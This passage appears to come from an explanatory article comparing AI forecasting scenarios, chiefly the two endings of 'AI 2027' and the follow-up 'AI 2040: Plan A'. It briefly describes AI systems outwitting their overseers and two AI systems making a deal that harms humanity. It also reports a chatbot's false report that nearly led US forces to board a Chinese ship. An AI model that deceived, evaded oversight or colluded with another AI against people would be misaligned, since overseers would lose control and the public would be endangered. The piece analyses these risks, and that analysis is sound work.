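### Scenarios that assume something else

Other scenarios, such as those from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describe AI progress stalling. If that happened, the events of *AI 2027* would not get past the first step, because no system would become capable enough to outwit its overseers. The erosion argument would still apply, since it doesn't depend on a future breakthrough. For example, the false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship came from a chatbot already in use.

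Ben Zweibelson, an American military theorist, has written a story about two AI systems at war with each other. In *AI 2027*, the two AI systems instead make a deal that harms humanity. No measured trend shows which outcome is more likely.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*, is about leaders who choose differently. The website of the group, AI Futures Project, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In November the group referred readers to the plan for the international agreement it hopes will follow an industry-wide pause. Four of the scenario's five authors worked on the plan, so the contrast doesn't come from a different school of thought about AI. But the plan is a recommendation, so it isn't evidence that governments will follow it.

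The clearest comparison is between the two endings of *AI 2027*. The second starts from the same models, warning signs and two-month lead as the first, but OpenBrain goes back to a weaker system that people can monitor. The company and the government bring in outside researchers and build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials. Most people still have little say over it, but humans remain in charge. Everything extrapolated from data is the same in both endings, and they differ because of a 6 to 4 vote that two members could have reversed.
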